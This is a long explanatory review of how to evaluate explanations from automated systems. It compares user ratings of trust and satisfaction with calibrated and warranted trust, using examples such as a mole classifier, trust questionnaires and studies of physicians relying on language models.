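# How to judge explanations of automated systems: calibrated trust or perceived trustworthiness

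## What is meant by an explanation, by trust and by trustworthiness

Automated systems now give advice or make decisions in work that people used to do alone, such as diagnosing illness, scoring loan applications and sorting job candidates. Most of these systems learned their task from data, and even their builders cannot easily follow how they turn an input into an output. The field of explainable artificial intelligence tries to address this by producing explanations. An explanation is any account that a person receives of how or why a system produced an output. Researchers and companies often recommend explanations because they make people trust a system. Critics reply that some systems do not deserve trust, and that an explanation should help people notice this.

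A doctor examines a mole on a patient's back and is inclined to order a biopsy. A diagnostic system classifies a photograph of the mole as harmless and displays a short written reason: the border is regular, the colour is even, and the patient's record shows no growth. The doctor cannot look inside the system, but she has to decide whether to follow its diagnosis. Following it would spare the patient a needless procedure if the diagnosis is right, but would leave a cancer untreated if it is wrong.

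In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) had 46 physicians in dermatology answer clinical questions alone. The physicians then saw the answer of a language model (a system that has learned from large amounts of text to produce text), along with the guidelines, textbooks and case reports it cited, and could change their own answers. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Across 736 decisions, the physicians changed 110 wrong answers to right ones and 23 right answers to wrong ones.

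### Kinds of explanation

Perhaps the most familiar kind of explanation highlights the parts of the input that most influenced the output. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) gives the example of a model that classifies a patient as having flu. The display marks sneezing and headache as evidence for flu and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it. For the mole, the display might be a coloured patch over one edge of the photograph.

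Other explanations approximate the system with a simpler stand-in, such as a short list of rules whose outputs resemble the system's. LIME, the method of Ribeiro and colleagues, builds a stand-in for one case at a time. It makes many altered copies of the case by deleting words or greying out patches of an image, records the system's output for each copy, and fits a simple model to those outputs, giving the most weight to the copies closest to the original. In their tests the simple model was a short list of weighted words or patches, so LIME's stand-in also supplies the highlighting. The stand-in approximates the system only near the case it was built for, so one that matches the system on one mole may not match it on the next.

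An explanation by similar cases would show the doctor earlier photographs that resemble hers, with their confirmed diagnoses. She can then judge whether the resemblance matters.

An explanation can also describe what would have changed the result. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, give the example of a rejected loan applicant who learns that the income on file was £30,000 and that £45,000 would have secured the loan. Ideally, the explanation gives the smallest change that would have been enough. It describes how the output depends on facts outside the system, so a bank can provide it without disclosing how its model works. The doctor might learn how much more irregular the border would have to be for the system to classify the mole as suspicious.

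Language models have added another kind of explanation, the written rationale, which is a few sentences of prose offered as the reason for the answer. This is what the doctor sees. A rationale can mention a regular border even if the border had no influence on the diagnosis. Researchers therefore separate faithfulness, how accurately an explanation reflects what produced the output, from plausibility, how convincing it seems to a person. Citations do not remove the problem, because an answer may not reflect the sources listed beneath it, as Chanda and colleagues note.

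A bare confidence score, say 90%, is the system's own estimate of how probable its output is, and it differs from an explanation because it comes without a reason. *How do we assess the trustworthiness of AI?* (Schlicker, Baum and colleagues, 2025) accordingly lists information about uncertainty separately from explanations. Ribeiro and colleagues discuss a photograph of an acoustic guitar that an image classifier labelled as electric, with a probability of 0.32 for electric and 0.24 for acoustic. The probabilities show that the classifier was far from certain, while the highlighted patch, which covered the fretboard, shows what led it to the wrong label. The doctor can test a score only against a long record, by counting whether about nine in ten of the diagnoses scored at 90% turned out right, but she can compare a reason with the patient in front of her, at least where it concerns something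 she can see.

### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

Trust is an attitude. The doctor trusts the system if she believes that it will classify moles correctly and accepts the risk that it will not. This follows Lee and See, who tie trust to situations of uncertainty and vulnerability in *Trust in automation* (2004). Some philosophers object that nobody can trust a machine, because trust in the full sense needs a partner who can act from good will or honour a commitment. On their view, the doctor merely relies on the system, much as she relies on her chair. Everett, Claessens and colleagues, in *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence* (2026), allow that this may be correct, but point out that people still treat AI systems as things they can trust. Participants in one study found it natural to say "I trust the AI" but not "I trust the moon". The objection has little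 force against the thinner notion of trust used here, which requires only a belief and an accepted risk.

Reliance is behaviour, so the doctor relies on the system when she follows its output and cancels the biopsy, whatever she thinks of it. If the waiting room is full, she might rely on a system she trusts little. She might also trust the system and order the biopsy anyway, because a missed cancer is much worse than an unnecessary cut. Lee and See add that self-confidence also affects reliance, since operators who think well of their own skill tend to keep control themselves. Reliance is appropriate when the doctor follows correct outputs and rejects wrong ones. Following a wrong output is overreliance, and rejecting a correct one is underreliance.

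Findings on trust are hard to compare because researchers have used the word for both an attitude and a behaviour. Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2022), in *Trust and Reliance in XAI*, compare two experiments that set out to measure trust. Lai and Tan asked people to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones, and found that highlighting and similar examples increased trust, which they defined as the share of cases in which people went along with the machine. Cheng and colleagues explained an algorithm for university admissions and found no effect on trust, which they measured with a questionnaire. These results do not contradict each other, because the first experiment measured reliance and the second measured an attitude, and one can change without the other. Scharowski and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which people rated some decision aids as more trustworthy than others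 but were equally likely to rely on all of them.

Trustworthiness is a system's ability to do what people rely on it for, and a good test result does not guarantee it. Ribeiro and colleagues describe a classifier that sorted online messages about atheism from messages about Christianity with 94% accuracy on held-out messages from the same collection. Much of its success came from words in the message headers, such as "Posting", that have nothing to do with religion. Its accuracy was 57.3% on web pages from elsewhere.

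Trustworthiness also depends on who is relying on the system and for what. Schlicker and colleagues imagine a system that classifies melanoma with 95% accuracy on light skin and 80% on dark skin. If two patients both require 90% accuracy, the system is trustworthy for the patient with light skin but not for the one with dark skin. The user's skill matters too. An accuracy of 85% may be enough for a novice who wants a system that does better than she would alone, while an expert with the same goal may need 95%.

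Perceived trustworthiness is the doctor's judgment of that ability, and she may be mistaken. She cannot observe the ability directly, so, according to Schlicker and colleagues, she infers it from cues such as published accuracy figures, a colleague's recommendation, the maker's logo, the look of the screen and the explanation itself. Her judgment will be accurate only if relevant cues are available and she notices them and gives them the right weight. She may never open the link to the figures for dark skin, or she may read them but give more weight to one well-written reason. An explanation is therefore one piece of evidence among several, and its value to her depends on how well it indicates whether the system is right.

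### Where the idea of calibration came from

*A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues, 2023) traces concern about misplaced trust to the 1980s, when studies found that users of computer-based decision aids tended to accept advice even when it was clearly incorrect. Operators also caused problems by ignoring sound information from their control systems. In 1987 Muir presented a model for calibrating users' trust in decision aids, that is, for matching it to what the aids could do. Bauhs and Cooke found early evidence in 1994 that this would be hard in practice. Information about an expert system helped people calibrate their confidence in its reliability but had little effect on their willingness to take its advice.

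In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley distinguished four ways in which people relate to automation: use, misuse, disuse and abuse. Use is the operator's voluntary decision to switch automation on or off. Misuse is overreliance, as when a doctor stops examining moles because the system does it for her. Disuse is neglect of automation that could have helped, commonly because of false alarms. Suppose that 5 patients in 1,000 have melanoma, and that a system flags all 5 of them along with 10% of the healthy patients. Only 5 of its roughly 105 alarms are real, and a doctor who has followed up a few dozen of them will start to ignore the rest. Abuse is when designers or managers automate a task without due regard for the effect on human performance. An example would be a hospital that installed the system and then cut appointments so short that the doctor could only approve its output.

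Lee and See connected misuse and disuse with trust. In one of their examples, the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* let a faulty navigation system carry the ship off course for 24 hours until it ran aground. In another, paper mill operators rejected automatic controllers that could have helped them. Lee and See describe how well trust fits a system under three headings.

A person's trust in a system is calibrated when it matches the system's capabilities. Trust that exceeds those capabilities is called overtrust and can lead to misuse, while trust that falls short of them is called distrust and can lead to disuse.

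Resolution is how finely trust distinguishes levels of capability. If the doctor's trust barely differs across several systems whose accuracy ranges from 60% to 95%, her resolution is poor, though she may still be well calibrated for one of them by luck.

Specificity is how closely trust is tied to a particular part of the system or a particular moment. If the system is strong on moles and weak on rashes, a doctor whose trust has high functional specificity trusts it on moles and doubts it on rashes. With high temporal specificity, her trust drops when the photograph is badly lit and recovers when the light is good.

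The last two headings matter because trust that is calibrated only in general is of limited use. Suppose the system is right nine times in ten and the doctor trusts every diagnosis to that degree. Her trust matches the system's overall ability, but she doesn't know which diagnosis in ten to reject. The patient with the mole needs her to judge whether this particular diagnosis is right.

Lee and See's advice to designers was "Design for appropriate trust not greater trust." They thought that a simpler, less capable system might sometimes serve people better than a more capable one whose workings people could not follow. Later writers have added that trust is warranted only if the system's trustworthiness caused it.

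### Explanation as a way to build trust

Work on explaining machine learning had a different emphasis, treating trust as a condition for adoption. Ribeiro and colleagues warned that users who do not trust a model will not use it, and they presented explanations as an important part of getting people to trust and use machine learning effectively. Wachter and colleagues likewise called trust essential for society to accept automated decisions. Neither group wanted people to trust systems regardless of whether the trust was deserved. Ribeiro and colleagues required explanations to be faithful and intelligible, and one of their experiments counts as a success because it lowered trust in a bad classifier. They deliberately trained the classifier to tell wolves from huskies using pictures in which every wolf stood in snow, so that it learned to detect snow. They showed 27 graduate students ten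 of its predictions, two of them wrong, and 10 students said they trusted it. After the students saw highlighting that picked out the snow, only 3 did. The size of the drop is uncertain because the students had all taken a course in machine learning and there was no comparison group that looked at the pictures a second time without the highlighting.

Yet the same paper holds that the highlighted fretboard enhances trust in the image classifier even though the label was wrong, because it shows that the classifier was not behaving unreasonably. That may be a fair judgment of the classifier in general, but it is bad guidance for someone who has to act on that one label.

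Everett and colleagues describe the evidence on whether explanations raise trust as mixed, but there are some signs that explanations can raise agreement when they should not. In a trial by Umerenkov and colleagues, summarised in *AI Consilium* (2026), explanations made physicians agree more with the suggested diagnoses even though the explanations contained errors. The dermatology experiment by Chanda and colleagues suggests the same. When physicians began with the right answer and the model was wrong, those who saw no support for the model in the cited sources kept their answer in 23 of 25 cases, while those who thought at least one source supported it kept theirs in 8 of 23. These numbers are small, and the impression of support was not randomly assigned, so physicians who were already wavering may have been more likely to see support. But when the model was right and the physician was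 wrong, physicians who saw support corrected their answer more often, in 93 of 121 cases compared with 17 of 50 for those who saw none.

A reason that makes the doctor more willing to follow the system therefore helps her patient when the diagnosis is right and harms him when it is wrong, and her trust may rise equally in both cases. More trust is an improvement only where the system deserves it. Should we judge an explanation by how much trust it creates, or by how well the doctor's trust then matches what the system can do?

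## The view that a good explanation is one that users trust and like

Many researchers judge explanations by asking the people who receive them. They consider an explanation good if users report that they trust the system more and are satisfied with what they learned about it.

### The case for asking users

Suppose the mole classifier is right more often than the doctor, but she ignores it because she sees no reason to believe its diagnoses. Its accuracy then doesn't help her patients. According to Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues (2023), in *Measures for explainable AI*, developers of early medical expert systems began building systems that explained themselves because doctors would not accept a diagnosis without an explanation. Hoffman and colleagues even suggest that the most direct way to evaluate such a system may be to see how hard it is to get prospective users to adopt it.

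Users also have some authority to judge whether an explanation works. Hoffman and colleagues hold that whether a statement is an explanation depends on what the person receiving it already knows and is trying to do. A list of weighted pixels might explain a diagnosis to an engineer but not to the doctor. If she says that it did not answer her question, the engineer has no basis for correcting her.

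Behaviour doesn't reveal everything that matters about an explanation. A loan applicant who learns why the bank refused her may have no decision left to make, so there is no later choice to observe. She can still report whether she understood the reason and whether the bank treated her as someone who was owed one. *Explainability in Focus*, Stumpf, Teso and Daly's report on a 2025 seminar about evaluating explanations, discusses a related idea called informational fairness, which concerns whether a person received sufficient, faithful and well-prepared information about a process. The applicant can judge whether the information was clear and sufficient for her, but not whether it was true.

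Finally, ratings are quick to collect. A participant can fill in a dozen in a couple of minutes, whereas a study of decisions needs many cases with known answers. Research groups that use the same items can also compare their scores. *Systematic Review of the Use and Modification* (2025), which reviews how researchers have used one popular trust scale, says such ratings are common because they are available and easy to use. It also warns that researchers can easily undermine a validated scale by altering it.

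### The questionnaires

Jian, Bisantz and colleagues (1998) developed that popular scale in *Foundations for an Empirically Determined Scale of Trust in Automated Systems*. They objected that earlier questionnaires reflected their makers' theories of trust, so they started from the words that people connect with it. Seven students of linguistics or English helped them arrive at 96 words, among them "honesty", "reliability" and "betray". Then 120 people rated how closely each word was related to trust or to distrust. Words rated high for trust were rated low for distrust (the correlations were about -0.95), so the researchers treated the two as opposites. In a last experiment, people rated how similar pairs of words were. The researchers sorted the words into clusters and wrote the scale's items from them.

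The version published in 2000 has 12 statements, which people rate from 1 (not at all) to 7 (extremely). The statements include "The system is deceptive", "I am wary of the system", "The system is dependable" and "I can trust the system". Researchers commonly reverse the scores of the negative statements, then average all 12 scores.

Expert reviewers for a database of rating scales at George Mason University note that the scale's makers did not report how they turned words into statements, and may never have tested the statements. Gutzwiller, Chiou and colleagues found in *Positive bias in the 'Trust in Automated Systems Survey'?* that the scale is skewed toward positive ratings, so an average above the midpoint is weak evidence that people trust a system. The skew has less effect on comparisons between two groups that filled in the same scale. Von Felten, Aeschbach and colleagues add that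 researchers often have to borrow trust questionnaires from other fields, without evidence that they work for AI.

Hoffman and colleagues assembled two scales for systems that explain themselves. The satisfaction scale has seven statements about the explanation, including that it "has sufficient detail" and "is useful to my goals", and users choose one of five levels of agreement with each. The trust scale has eight statements about the system, such as "I am confident in the [tool]. I feel that it works well" and "I like using the system for decision making".

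A high score on this trust scale is not always a good sign. One statement includes "I can count on it to be correct all the time". No diagnostic system is correct all the time, so a doctor who understands the classifier well should disagree, which will lower her trust score. Another statement is about whether the tool works quickly. Stumpf and colleagues remark that the questionnaire tends to include concepts other than trust. Both trust scales also average statements about the user's attitude, such as being wary, with judgments of the system, such as its being dependable, so the score doesn't separate the user's attitude from perceived trustworthiness.

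Hoffman and colleagues define satisfaction as the degree to which users feel that they understand a system well enough, and they caution that users can feel this when their understanding is patchy or wrong. They therefore recommend using these scales alongside tests of understanding, such as having users predict what the system will do, and measures of how well the user and the system perform together.

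### Selling an item or helping someone judge it

Researchers on recommender systems, which suggest films, books or other products, found early on that asking users about explanations has limits. A shop gains when an explanation persuades a customer to buy a book, whether or not she enjoys it. In 2000 Herlocker, Konstan and Riedl showed people many explanations of a film recommendation and asked how likely they would be to see the film. People said they were most likely to see it when the explanation was a bar chart of ratings from people with similar tastes.

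In *Explaining Recommendations*, Bilgic and Mooney (2005) argued that this result concerned promotion, or how well an explanation persuades people to take the item. They wanted to know how well an explanation helps people judge whether they will like the item. They called this satisfaction, though Hoffman and colleagues use that word for a feeling rather than the accuracy of a judgment.

In Bilgic and Mooney's experiment, participants first rated some books so that a recommender could learn their tastes. The recommender then picked a new book for each participant and showed an explanation without the title or author. The participant rated the book from the explanation alone, then read about the book and rated it again. If the explanation had helped the participant judge the book accurately, the two ratings would agree. Bilgic and Mooney compared three kinds of explanation: a bar chart of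 similar readers' ratings, a list of keywords from the book's description that fitted the participant's taste, and a list of the participant's earlier ratings that had most influenced the recommendation.

When shown the bar chart, people overestimated the books, rating them clearly higher than they did once they knew what the books were. Their estimates were more accurate when the explanation showed keywords or their own earlier ratings. The bar chart was therefore the least informative kind of explanation, although it had been the most persuasive. A likely reason is that a recommender of this sort picks books that similar readers rated highly, so the chart looks favourable for almost every book it recommends. A written reason that sounded equally convincing for every diagnosis would have the same fault.

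The second rating was still an estimate, since participants had only read about the book. But it was better informed than the first, which is enough to show that the chart inflated people's expectations.

### Miller's objections

Miller (2022), in *Are we measuring trust correctly in explainability, interpretability, and transparency research?*, makes a similar complaint about research on explanations in general. According to Miller, participants in most studies fill in a trust scale after seeing an explanation, and the researchers count a higher score as a success. Yet the researchers usually can't tell whether the participants should trust the system. Suppose doctors who see highlighted patches give the mole classifier an average of 5.5 on the seven-point scale, and doctors who see only the diagnosis give it 4.5. These scores could be the same whether the classifier is right 95% of the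 time, when the extra point may be welcome, or 60% of the time, when the highlighting has probably done harm.

Miller proposes deliberately varying the system's trustworthiness. Researchers could add random errors to a copy of the classifier and measure trust in both the original and the copy, with and without the explanation. A good explanation should lower trust in a system that is worse than people thought. Ribeiro and colleagues partly did this in their wolf and husky experiment, but did not test whether the same highlighting would have left trust in a good classifier intact.

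Defenders of ratings can argue that more trust is a gain when the system is sound. This is a reasonable argument for a hospital that has tested one classifier thoroughly and only wants doctors to use it. It is less convincing for a method of explanation, because developers will attach the method to many systems, including poor ones. Even the hospital's classifier will be wrong about some patients, and a single trust score at the end of a session cannot show whether the doctor believed the wrong diagnoses as readily as the right ones.

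Miller also objects that a scale records only what people say. A participant who circles 6 next to "I can trust the system" has risked nothing. Miller contrasts this with demonstrated trust, which people show by relying on a machine when something is at stake, and cites experiments in which people's ratings did not match their actions. Scharowski and colleagues likewise describe decision aids that people rated differently but relied on equally. Miller argues that researchers who want to observe demonstrated trust need a task with a measurable result, something participants can lose, such as a small bonus payment, and a free choice about whether to rely on the machine. Miller warns against reading too much into such stakes, and losing a bonus is certainly much less serious than missing a cancer.

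The point about stated trust is weaker than the point about unknown trustworthiness. Behaviour is also an imperfect guide to trust, as the example of the doctor with the full waiting room shows. Miller accepts that stated trust matters. It affects whether people adopt a system, and nobody should want an explanation that makes people rely more on a system they say they do not trust. Ideally, researchers would measure both stated trust and behaviour and find that they agree.

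### Whether ratings predict performance

The difference between ratings and performance matters in practice because ratings can fail to predict how well people perform with a system, so researchers can't simply use them as a measure that is easier to collect. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, tested whether such substitutes work, using decisions about the fat content of meals. In some evaluations, participants did an artificial "proxy task" in which they used the explanation to predict what the system would decide. In others, they made the decision themselves with the system's help. Results on the proxy task did not predict results on the real one. Ratings of trust and preference did not predict performance either, even when the same people gave the ratings and made the decisions.

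The proxy task may have failed because it forces people to study the explanation, while someone making a decision can skim or skip it. The failure of the ratings matters more directly for design. In *Perceived System Predictability*, Schuff, Adel and Vu (2026) summarise the finding that users can prefer and trust one version of a decision aid even though they perform worse with it than with another. A developer who chose between the two versions by questionnaire would pick the one that users perform worse with.

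Schuff and colleagues ran an experiment with 200 people and a deliberately simple program that labelled restaurant reviews as positive or negative by adding up scores for individual words. Participants studied 20 examples, with the influence of each word shown by colour, by a bar chart or not at all. They then predicted the program's output for new sentences and rated how predictable it seemed. Colouring made the program seem more predictable than bar charts did, but it did not improve predictions. Adding random noise to the program made predictions worse without making the program seem less predictable, and participants who trusted the program more predicted its output less accurately.

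However, when a statistical model allowed for trust, noise and several other factors, people who found the program more predictable made somewhat better predictions. This link is fragile, because the simple correlation between the two was close to zero (0.05). The experiment also gives a reason for caution about any single rating. Compared with bar charts, colouring raised perceived predictability but lowered trust, so a researcher could call it the better or the worse display depending on which rating the questionnaire asked for.

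Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, examined the written reasoning that language models display with their answers. They had OpenAI's GPT-5 solve problems in arithmetic, logic and factual reasoning, and presented the reasoning in six formats. These were a direct answer, plain steps, a chain of steps with a count of how many of five attempts had agreed on the answer, a plan followed by its execution, a series of smaller subproblems, and a general template applied to the problem. They kept only problems that GPT-5 had answered correctly in every format, then planted a single error in some of the reasoning.

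Fifty people, recruited through announcements in university classes, looked for errors in one problem and rated the reasoning for another. At the end they chose the format they preferred overall.

| Format | Preferred overall | Planted error located | False alarms on correct reasoning | Stated reliance (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 6% | 60.0% | 12.5% | 3.32 |
| Plain steps | 22% | 95.5% | 7.7% | 4.04 |
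| One chain with agreement score | 0% | 73.2% | 12.5% | 3.37 |
| Plan, then execution | 26% | 57.1% | 19.2% | 3.88 |
| Subproblems | 22% | 90.5% | 20.8% | 3.52 |
| Template | 14% | 52.2% | 17.4% | 3.54 |

Participants located the planted error most often when the reasoning was presented as plain steps, and they also reported the fewest errors that weren't there. The plan was the most popular format, but participants located little more than half of the errors with it. Lim and colleagues conclude that people's preferences differ from what helps them evaluate an answer.

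This evidence is weak. The plan beat plain steps by only 13 votes to 11. Each person saw each format once in the error-finding task, so the percentages rest on few judgments. The false-alarm rates of 7.7% and 20.8% would fit 2 mistakes in 26 and 5 in 24, a difference of three mistakes. The formats also differed in length and wording, either of which could have affected how easy errors were to find.

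The clearest mismatch between participants' opinions and their performance was with the subproblems format. When Lim and colleagues asked which format best supported critical evaluation, 16 of the 50 participants chose subproblems, more than chose any other, and 13 chose it as the best for locating errors. It had the highest false-alarm rate of the six formats, but participants still found most of the planted errors in it, so their opinion of it was only partly wrong.

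Ratings of individual pieces of reasoning differed from the final vote. Participants rated plain steps highest for how much they would rely on the reasoning and how easy it was to understand, and they also found errors best in plain steps. The rated reasoning had no planted errors, so high reliance was appropriate, but the ratings don't show whether participants would have rated incorrect reasoning lower.

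### What ratings are still good for

User ratings are more useful for catching bad explanations than for certifying good ones. If a doctor says she could not follow an automated system's written reason for a diagnosis, that is good evidence that the explanation failed her, because people who are lost usually know it. Her saying that she understood it perfectly would be weaker evidence that it worked, since people often overestimate how well they understand complicated things.

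Users' ratings are also the natural way to find out whether people will put up with an explanation. Schuff and colleagues draw a parallel with a study by Deslauriers and colleagues, which compared lectures with classes that made students work actively. Students learned more in the active classes but felt that they had learned less, apparently because they mistook effort for failure. A teacher who looked only at test scores would not have known that students might turn against the better method. Similarly, an explanation that made the doctor check the border of the mole herself might improve her decisions but annoy her so much that she switched it off.

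Ratings and performance sometimes agree. In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Silva and colleagues (2022) tested a questionnaire about explanations on 286 people who answered questions with the help of a virtual agent. Its scores correlated with measures of both trust and performance. Ratings and accuracy also agreed in an experiment with questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. But a researcher testing a new explanation cannot tell from the ratings alone whether they will agree with performance.

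Stumpf and colleagues recommend asking people how well they understand a system and then testing them, because the gap between their answers and their test results is itself informative. A doctor who says she can predict a classifier's mistakes, but fails when tested, is likely to rely on it too much.

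## The view that a good explanation produces warranted trust

*Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues, 2021) proposes that a good explanation leads people to trust a system because it is trustworthy, and to distrust it if it is not. This standard is meant to address a limitation of trust scores, which cannot show whether a system deserves the trust that people report. Miller, a co-author of the paper, later criticised trust scales.

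### Risk and contracts

Jacovi and colleagues also treat trust as a belief combined with an accepted risk. Trusting lets a person anticipate behaviour that she cannot be sure of, so trust requires risk. A loan officer who uses an automated credit score takes a risk because the score may be wrong and the applicant may default. She trusts the score only if she knows this could happen and would mind if it did.

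Someone who already knows the answer, or loses nothing by a wrong one, is not trusting the system when she agrees with it. Much of the research on explanations therefore does not test trust. Jacovi and colleagues examined seven text datasets used to test explanations and judged that a person would both need the system's help and suffer from its mistakes in only two or three of them. They used text length as a crude measure of need, but many of the tasks plainly have nothing at stake.

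Trust must also concern a particular behaviour of the system. Jacovi and colleagues call this expected behaviour a contract, whether or not anyone has written it down, and they want researchers to state it. A contract might be that the system is accurate, treats applicants of different races equally, or keeps data private. A doctor may have good reason to trust a mole classifier's accuracy but none to trust its handling of patient records, and a display of the pixels that influenced a classification will not help her judge how it handles the records. A contract also applies only within a context, such as when the photographs resemble the ones the classifier learned from.

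Jacovi and colleagues conclude that trusting a model to fulfil the contract of being correct means trusting that one can tell where it is correct. They imagine a model that does no better than a coin toss overall but is right more often on some kinds of case than on others. Suppose that a mole classifier classifies 90% of well-lit photographs and 10% of badly lit ones correctly, and that half of all photographs are badly lit. It is right half the time. An explanation that revealed this pattern would let the doctor accept the classifier's output on well-lit photographs and reject it on the rest, which would make her right 90% of the time.

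### When trust is warranted

A system is trustworthy with respect to a contract if it can keep that contract. Trust is warranted if this ability causes it, and unwarranted if something else does. Jacovi and colleagues count one thing as a cause of another if changing the first changes the second, as in an experiment. If making the classifier worse at diagnosing moles would lower the doctor's trust, her trust is warranted. *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) describes this kind of experiment as the typical way to test trust, although researchers who vary a system's quality usually measure reliance.

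Suppose the doctor trusts the classifier because its screen looks professional. Professional screens and accurate classifiers often go together, because companies with large budgets tend to build both. But if the company kept the screen and replaced the classifier with a worse one, she would trust the new one just as much. Her trust is therefore unwarranted, even if the present classifier is excellent. Jacovi and colleagues cite work by Ghassemi and colleagues in which an interface made doctors more confident in a tool without making them significantly more accurate.

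If polished screens and good classifiers usually go together, a doctor who knows this can reasonably treat a polished screen as some evidence that the classifier is good. But this evidence is easy to fake. Once companies notice that polished screens persuade doctors, the makers of poor classifiers will buy them too, and the connection she relied on will weaken.

In another respect, the definition is too lenient. Trust counts as warranted if any change in the system's ability could change it, and nearly all trust passes that test. Even a doctor who trusted a classifier because of its impressive screen would stop trusting it if it called every freckle a melanoma. It seems more useful to ask how much trust changes when the system gets better or worse by a realistic amount. Jacovi and colleagues do this when they discuss measurement, treating the size of the change as the degree to which trust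 is warranted. Treating warrant as a matter of degree also makes sense because trust usually has several causes, and the screen may account for only part of it.

Distrust is more than the absence of trust, since a doctor who has never heard of the classifier neither trusts nor distrusts it. She distrusts it if she believes it may break the contract and refuses to depend on it, and her distrust is warranted if the system's inability to keep the contract causes it. Jacovi and colleagues therefore revise the common claim that explanations exist to increase trust. In their version, an explanation may help make a system more trustworthy, raise trust in a trustworthy system or raise distrust in an untrustworthy one, always with respect to a stated contract. The highlighting that exposed the snow detector raised distrust in this way.

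### Trust from reasoning and trust from a record

Trust can be warranted because the user sees how a system reasons, which Jacovi and colleagues call intrinsic trust. The user has to understand the system's true reasoning, and that reasoning has to match her existing idea of good reasoning. A doctor expects a sound diagnosis to depend on the border and colour of the mole, not on the background of the photograph. If an explanation shows that the classifier used the border, she has a reason to trust the classifier.

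An unfaithful explanation cannot produce warranted trust, because a doctor who approved it would be approving reasoning that never took place. A faithful and simple explanation can also fail. A patient might follow every step of a short decision tree and still not know whether the steps make medical sense, because he has no expectations to compare them with.

A faithful explanation can also reduce warranted trust when a system is better than the expert. Suppose the classifier has picked up a real sign of melanoma that dermatologists do not know about. The explanation would show it relying on something that looks irrelevant, so the doctor would trust it too little. An explanation that matches her expectations is evidence of good reasoning only to the extent that those expectations are right.

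Extrinsic trust comes from how a system behaves, much as patients trust a doctor with a long history of correct diagnoses. The evidence may be an expert's opinion, results from actual use or performance on a set of test cases. Jacovi and colleagues describe extrinsic trust as essentially trust in the evaluation. It is warranted only if the test cases resemble the cases to come, conditions have not changed since, and the score measures what the contract covers. The test cases were unrepresentative for the classifier that sorted messages about religion by words in their headers. The score itself can be the problem for a contract such as fairness, because fairness has several formal measures that no system can satisfy all at once.

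### Trust that is right by luck

Calibration is about the level of trust and warrant is about its cause, though researchers often use "calibrated" and "warranted" interchangeably. Ferrario and Loi (2022), in *How Explainability Contributes to Trust in AI*, point out that a causal link between a system's trustworthiness and a person's trust doesn't determine how much trust she should have, and that calibrated trust need not be warranted. The invented cases below show how trust can have one of these properties without the other. In these cases, the doctor's trust means the accuracy she expects from the mole classifier.

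| What her trust rests on | Actual accuracy | Accuracy she expects | What she would expect if accuracy fell to 60% | Calibrated? | Warranted? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnoses she has compared with biopsies | 90% | 90% | 60% | Yes | Yes |
| A polished screen | 90% | 90% | 90% | Yes, by luck | No |
| Comparisons with biopsies, easy moles only | 80% | 95% | 75% | No | Yes |
| A polished screen | 70% | 90% | 90% | No | No |

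The doctor whose trust is right by luck will do as well as the one who compared diagnoses with biopsies, until the classifier changes. The doctor who tested only easy moles would trust the classifier less if it got worse, but her trust is always too high, and she needs harder test cases. A good explanation should therefore make trust respond to the system's quality and bring that trust to about the right level.

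Ferrario and Loi compare such luck with the cases that the philosopher Edmund Gettier described in 1963, in which someone has a well-supported belief that is true only by accident. They think that such trust, justified but not warranted, is of little practical interest. That seems hasty, because these cases can arise when companies update their systems. A doctor may read a careful evaluation of a classifier that has since been replaced by a new version, which happens to be equally accurate. Her belief that the classifier is accurate is reasonable and true, but she would have believed the same if the new version had been worse.

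### How people judge a system from cues

A system's trustworthiness can cause trust only if the cues people judge it by reflect how trustworthy it is. Schlicker and colleagues model this step on how people judge strangers. For example, people who meet a talkative woman in colourful clothes infer that she is extraverted, but they may be wrong.

People can misjudge a system when they rely on an irrelevant cue, one that does not vary with the system's quality. Test results vary closely with quality, and a brand's popularity only weakly. A human-like manner may not vary with quality at all, because developers can give one to any system, yet people tend to trust human-like systems more. The written reason on the doctor's screen is a relevant cue only if it would be different when the diagnosis was wrong.

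Companies may also withhold relevant cues, such as information about their training data, and people may overlook cues or weigh them badly. Schlicker and colleagues cite evidence that a few personal experiences affect lay people's judgments more than large-scale tests do, and that errors have more effect when they come early. But a few experiences can mislead. A classifier with 80% accuracy has about an 11% chance of getting its first ten diagnoses right, and a doctor who saw this happen could easily think the system was much more accurate than it is.

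Many cues come from other people. Designers, certifiers, managers and colleagues judge a system by their own standards and pass on their judgments through things like manuals, labels and recommendations. A designer might report a classifier's accuracy but leave out the share of melanomas it finds. If 5 patients in 1,000 have melanoma, a system that labels every mole harmless is 99.5% accurate but finds no melanomas. Some cues are deliberately deceptive, such as the fraudulent data in the Volkswagen emissions scandal, which Schlicker and colleagues cite. *Designing for Responsible Trust in AI Systems* (2022) warns that well-meaning designers can also mislead people if they assume that users assess all the available information perfectly.

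A related study by Schlicker, Lechner and colleagues found that reported trust in one type of AI system ranged from none to complete. Participants had different benchmarks for a trustworthy system and found and used cues in different ways, and third-party involvement in development and testing strongly influenced their judgments. So nobody can certify that a method of explanation produces warranted trust for everyone. For example, a faithful display may warrant a dermatologist's trust, while a patient may be able to judge the same display only by how scientific it looks.

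### Whether explanations justify less checking

Ferrario and Loi accept the causal definition but doubt that explanations can meet it in medicine. They think of trust as relying on something with little or no monitoring. A doctor monitors a system by checking its outputs, for example by asking a colleague or looking for errors in the data. On their account, an explanation fosters trust in a system only if it gives her good grounds to believe the system is trustworthy and, through that belief, leads her to check less.

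They illustrate this with four doctors. One knows the system's error patterns from long use and checks little, which is the kind of trust they have in mind. A more careful colleague has equally good grounds for trust but still checks everything. An enthusiast checks little because other doctors praised the tool or because it is pleasant to use. A newcomer has no evidence yet and sensibly checks a great deal.

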